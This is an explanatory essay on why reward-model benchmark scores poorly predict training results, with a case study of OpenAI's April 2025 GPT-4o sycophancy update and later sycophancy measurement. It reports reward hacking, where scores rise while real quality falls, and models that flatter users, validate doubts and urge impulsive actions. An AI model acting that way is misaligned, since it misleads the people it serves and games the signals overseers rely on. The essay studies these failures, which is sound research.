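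One study tested whether reward models' accuracy on a personalised benchmark predicts the quality of the answers they help produce, using six reward models and a very small language model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. A larger Qwen model judged how well the answers met each user's list of requirements. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the final result was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.

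With six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so none of these figures is distinguishable from zero. They also depend heavily on one reward model, InternLM2 1.8B, which had the lowest accuracy of the six, at about 54%, yet came second in both downstream tests. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.7 and 0.9. The paper defends its rankings with narrow confidence intervals based on roughly a thousand pairs per subject. These intervals show that each reward model's accuracy is measured precisely, but the correlation is still calculated from only six reward models.

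The PPO runs were also unstable. Ma and colleagues ran PPO without the penalty for departing from the reference model, and training with two of the six reward models made the language model worse on average. With best-of-16, all six improved it. The Skywork model that leads the published RewardBench 2 ranking, with a score of 84.1, came fifth of six with best-of-16 and fourth with PPO.

### Training finds answers that the benchmark lacks

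A reward model that slightly overrates long answers may lose few points on a benchmark whose fixed answers are similar in length, but reinforcement learning keeps producing new answers and can exploit the bias thousands of times. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised Arena-Hard scores mainly by making answers longer, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. A higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better Arena-Hard result.

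Accuracy also depends on whose answers the reward model has to rank. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trained one reward model on UltraFeedback's answers and another on answers from the language model they planned to train. The first was right on 76% of UltraFeedback pairs but only 59% of pairs from the language model. The second was right on 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of pairs from the language model. A benchmark made of other models' answers would have given the first a higher score, although the second was more accurate on the answers it would have to score. The researchers found that reward models like the first, with high accuracy on other models' answers but low accuracy on the language model's own, trained the language model poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, in which the score rises while real quality falls.

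Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the language model, so it avoids part of this problem, but not all of it. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of models that describe images, retrained a reward model on checked outputs from the model whose captions it would rank. The retrained reward model picked better captions, but its benchmark accuracy fell.

### Accuracy ignores the distance between scores

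Suppose two reward models score the same four typical answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The first gives −0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the second gives 0.48, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. They rank the answers identically, so they have the same accuracy. They also work equally well for best-of-n, which uses only the top answer. But reinforcement learning uses the size of the differences, and the second model gives good and bad answers almost the same score.

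Razin and colleagues proved that this slows training. If the variance of the scores on the language model's own answers is low, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

1 / variance^(1/3)

The variance is 0.1125 for the first reward model and 0.000125 for the second, which is 900 times smaller, so this lower limit is almost ten times as high for the second. GRPO should be less sensitive to this difference, because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group of answers.

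In one experiment, researchers used a reward model as the stand-in for human preference and made a copy with the same rankings but compressed scores. The copy was therefore perfectly accurate, yet it improved the language model more slowly than reward models that were right only about two thirds of the time. Across six reward models, after one pass over the data, true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the reward scores and a negative correlation with accuracy. Including the artificial copy among the six helps to explain the negative correlation. Accuracy still mattered over longer training, as inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner and some eventually did harm.

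The variance of the rewards depends on the language model as well as the reward model. When the researchers trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models, so no single ranking of the reward models could have been right for all of them.

### Some mistakes do no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) add in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that a benchmark treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a language model's typical answers score 0.3, and a reward model wrongly gives a chosen answer 0.1 and a rejected one 0.2, the benchmark counts an error. But both scores are below average, so training generally moves the language model away from both answers, and the error has little effect.

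A reward model's mistake can even help training. Suppose a model often answers bad news with stock sympathy, which deserves a score of 0.8, and only rarely responds to what the person said, which deserves 1. Reinforcement learning strengthens common answers faster than rare ones, so the model may settle on stock sympathy and take a very long time to move on. A reward model that wrongly gave stock sympathy a low score would prevent this. The researchers proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long in a simplified setting, but they did not prove it for full language models.

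They then adjusted accuracy to ignore the harmless mistakes, and trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. The adjusted measure usually predicted the results better than plain accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. Here too, another reward model judged the results instead of people, so the correlations don't directly measure how well either measure predicts human judgement.

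### The right verdict for the wrong reason

A benchmark may also give a reward model full credit for choosing the right reply for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says they froze during a presentation. One reply is sympathetic and offers tips in a bulleted list, and the other is clinical. A reasoning reward model correctly picks the first, but gives the bullet points as its reason. Training on many verdicts like this could make a language model write more lists without making its replies more sympathetic.

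Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B are reward models that give reasons for their verdicts, and their scores differed by less than a point on each of three benchmarks. Researchers used each to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with RRM-32B collapsed in performance on other tests. Gemini 3 Pro then compared the reward models' reasons with reference explanations. On the RewardBench 2 pairs, RRM-32B gave poor reasons for 37% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20% for Qwen3-14B.

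Across all the reward models used for training, plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the final result, while a score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of that gap comes from the collapsed run. For the six other reward models, the published scores give correlations of about 0.65 to 0.81 for plain accuracy. So accuracy ranked those six fairly well but failed to identify the one that did serious damage. It is also uncertain whether the reasons a model writes down are the ones that determined its verdict.

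The choice of reward model also affected skills outside chat. When Qwen3-8B was trained with a reward model that had learned only from verdicts, its score rose from 72.8 to 84.3 on WildBench but fell from 67.6 to 58.3 on a mathematics competition. When the reward model had also learned to give sound reasons, Qwen3-8B reached 89.2 on WildBench and lost only about three points in mathematics.

### Choosing a reward model for tone

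For someone training a warmer assistant, a very low RewardBench 2 score is a good reason to reject a reward model. Above roughly 50, the score gives little guidance for PPO, and it doesn't measure warmth. A benchmark closer to the task may predict results slightly better. *PRMB* (2026), which covers counselling conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-n results, compared with 0.63 for RewardBench 2. The gap is small, and the study scored the selected replies by how closely their wording matched a counsellor's, which doesn't measure whether they would comfort someone.

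A more useful test is to sample several replies per prompt from the model that will be trained, have people choose the warmer ones, and count how often the reward model agrees. The same replies show whether its scores are far enough apart to train on, and whether they simply rise with length or the number of emoji. If the reward model will only label pairs for DPO, the gap between scores matters much less, because the labels record only which reply scored higher.

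Even this test covers only the replies the model writes before training. A short trial run shows how training with the reward model changes the replies, provided that someone reads the new ones and repeats the ground-truth tests. *PoEM* (2026) can reduce the number of runs by combining models already trained with other reward models to predict the result of training with a new one. It reproduced the whole gain in reward when the other reward models were five smaller ones trained on the same preference data as the new one, and 60% of the gain when they were nine from other groups. However, it predicts how far the reward will rise, which does not establish that the model will improve, since the reward was also rising in the run that collapsed under RRM-32B.

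## A deployed case: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update caused the model to flatter users, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within four days. Part of the training had rewarded the model for answers that users would rate highly.

OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). According to the April post, OpenAI wanted the model's default personality to feel "more intuitive and effective across a variety of tasks". OpenAI wrote in May that the updated model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

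OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report the exchange in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

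### Thumbs-up as a reward

OpenAI trains its chat models with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, which combines several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory.

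A thumbs-up comes from the person who asked the question, which is an advantage over most emotional support datasets, where strangers did the labelling. But a user who is wrong about something may well reward an answer that agrees with them.

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". It doesn't explain what that signal was or give any weights, but a simple example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the total reward is

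total = primary score + w × thumbs score

For example, a frank reply might have a primary score of 0.8 and a thumbs score of 0.5, and a flattering reply 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs score has a weight w of 0.3, the frank reply has the higher total, 0.95 to 0.87. Raising w to 0.6 is alone enough to put the flattering reply ahead, 1.14 to 1.10.

The example also suggests why OpenAI could have missed the problem when it tested the changes one at a time. Two changes that each had the same effect as adding 0.3 to w would look harmless alone and favour flattery only when combined. OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this happened, with changes that "had looked beneficial individually" together pushing the model towards flattery.

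Meta has run a controlled comparison of the kind missing from OpenAI's account. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a reply a heart emoji. They then trained three versions of Llama 3 70B that differed only in the weight on this prediction (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

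Hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and by 28% with the larger one. The most visible change was a more "positive and bubbly" tone. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and under strong optimisation the model learned to write closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" In the results section, the helpfulness and safety scores both fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight, despite the introduction's claim that the gains came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". Those scores came from other reward models, so they don't show how much accuracy the model lost. Still, this is good evidence that adding users' reactions to the reward can change a model's tone and lower its scores on other objectives, even when their weights stay the same.

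### What each test covered before launch

| Test | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | generally good |
| A/B tests | ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small group of users | users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers | how the model felt in conversation | some thought it slightly off |
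| Sycophancy evaluation | none in the launch process | none |

The offline evaluations could look good because most of what they covered has little to do with flattery; a model can solve equations and still praise a bad business plan. MMLU and GSM8K missed most of the damage in the Oxford group's warm models for the same reason. OpenAI's evaluations did include personality, but the company concluded that they weren't broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy. Its safety evaluations focused mainly on malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect a model that was too agreeable with ordinary ones.

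The A/B tests, which gave different versions of the model to separate groups of users and compared the results, had a different weakness. OpenAI's metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also used as a training reward. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattery would therefore do well on this test because of the flattery, and the persona experiments were circular in the same way.

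According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, users preferred the responses of the winning candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) shows how both measures can improve while the advice gets worse. In its experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who talked to the sycophantic one rated its responses 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again. They also felt 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, effects that an A/B test would not have recorded.

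This doesn't fully explain why an update that did well with test users caused such a backlash. Cheng and colleagues' chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as ordinary commercial models did, while HH was conspicuously effusive. Perhaps people enjoy flattery at first but find it grating after twenty answers, which would fit OpenAI's statement that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Or the people who complained may not have been typical, since public complaints, like thumbs-up ratings, aren't a random sample.

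Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and the two accounts differ on what they reported. OpenAI wrote in May that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. A member of the team said that HH had seemed too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user. Both accounts say that OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well.

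The missing test would have compared how often the old and updated models gave in to a mistaken user or praised a bad plan. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as mirroring users and emotional reliance, but had not made this work part of the launch process. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

### A diagnosis without a control run

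OpenAI is a good source for the dates, the tests it ran and the decision to launch, particularly since that decision reflects badly on it. It is a weaker source for the cause, because it has published no training data, no sycophancy scores for the versions before and after the update, and no results from a training run without the thumbs signal. It says only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

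The rollback is some evidence that the update made things worse, but it removed every change at once, so it can't show which one was responsible. The restored version also had the problem, so some of the sycophancy was older than the April update. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic, Fortune reported. The restored version dated from late March and was one of those updates, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding. It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was, since the April account describes them as a regular part of training and the May account calls them an additional signal.

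Research on other models makes OpenAI's explanation plausible but incomplete. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three human preference datasets validated the user. In Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was more validating in 28.4% of pairs and less validating in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. When the user had made an invalid moral claim, the gap was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values, the gap was 1.5 points overall and −2.3 points for invalid moral claims. So votes from chatbot users can favour agreement where it does most harm, but this depends on the voters and the question.

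The same researchers tested the effect of personal context, which is relevant to OpenAI's changes to memory. Across 14 models, adding a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly. A written profile only roughly approximates ChatGPT's memory, but the result makes it more plausible that memory contributed.

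Training without any preference signal can also increase sycophancy. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 after its final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It echoed users' opinions 93.5% of the time, up from 81.8% after preference training, a larger increase than preference training had caused. They also identified a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset activated it. In all three model families, the four highest-scoring datasets were for SFT. This method can't prove that those datasets caused the behaviour, but the findings are a reason not to assume that the thumbs signal fully explains GPT-4o's sycophancy.

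To settle the question, OpenAI would need to retrain the April model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory changes, and compare each version with the original on the same sycophancy test.

### Sycophancy as a score

In its April account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between several personalities. In May it added sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an early trial for volunteers. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with personality, reliability and similar behavior, even when A/B tests look good.

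GPT-5, released in August 2025, was OpenAI's next major model and the first real test of these promises. In training it, OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the following results, where lower is better.

| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed conversations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
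| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses from the fast version were 69% less common than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less common among paid users. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculates the score, or whether it used the same grader for training and evaluation. If it did, the fixed-conversation results could overstate the improvement, as the A/B tests did for GPT-4o. The real-user figures would have the same problem, although they come from a more natural sample.

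*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), a study of chatbot interfaces, reports that many users found GPT-5 cold and that OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. The following month OpenAI made ChatGPT warmer again, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). The commercial pressure that favoured HH remained, so developers have to repeat sycophancy tests after every change of tone.

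Tests from outside OpenAI show that the problem extended beyond one update and one company. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 commercial and open models 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The much newer models in *FIGS* still had the problem.

Comparing models over time is difficult because small details of a test can change which model looks more sycophantic. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, a benchmark that measures whether a model abandons its answer when a user objects. The models did give in, but how often depended partly on where the instruction on answer format appeared in the prompt. Another difficulty is that agreement is often right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues label whether each claim deserves agreement before they grade the response. Their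 automated grader matched the majority of human labellers on 92% of 299 examples.

OpenAI's more recent reports put more emphasis on vulnerable users. *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, reports tests of emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm in long conversations with simulated users. It has no section on sycophancy. The risks it tests are related to sycophancy, but a model could discourage dependence and still agree with a false claim.

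The August test results also conflicted, as they had in April 2025. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. Tests with real users showed no increase in bad responses, and OpenAI released the model while it investigated the difference. This decision is easier to defend than the one in 2025, because the simulations were deliberately difficult and the live tests measured bad responses rather than whether users were pleased. But OpenAI had committed to blocking launches over warning signs from imperfect tests, and it again released a model when live results looked better than those of another test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a month later, reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation.
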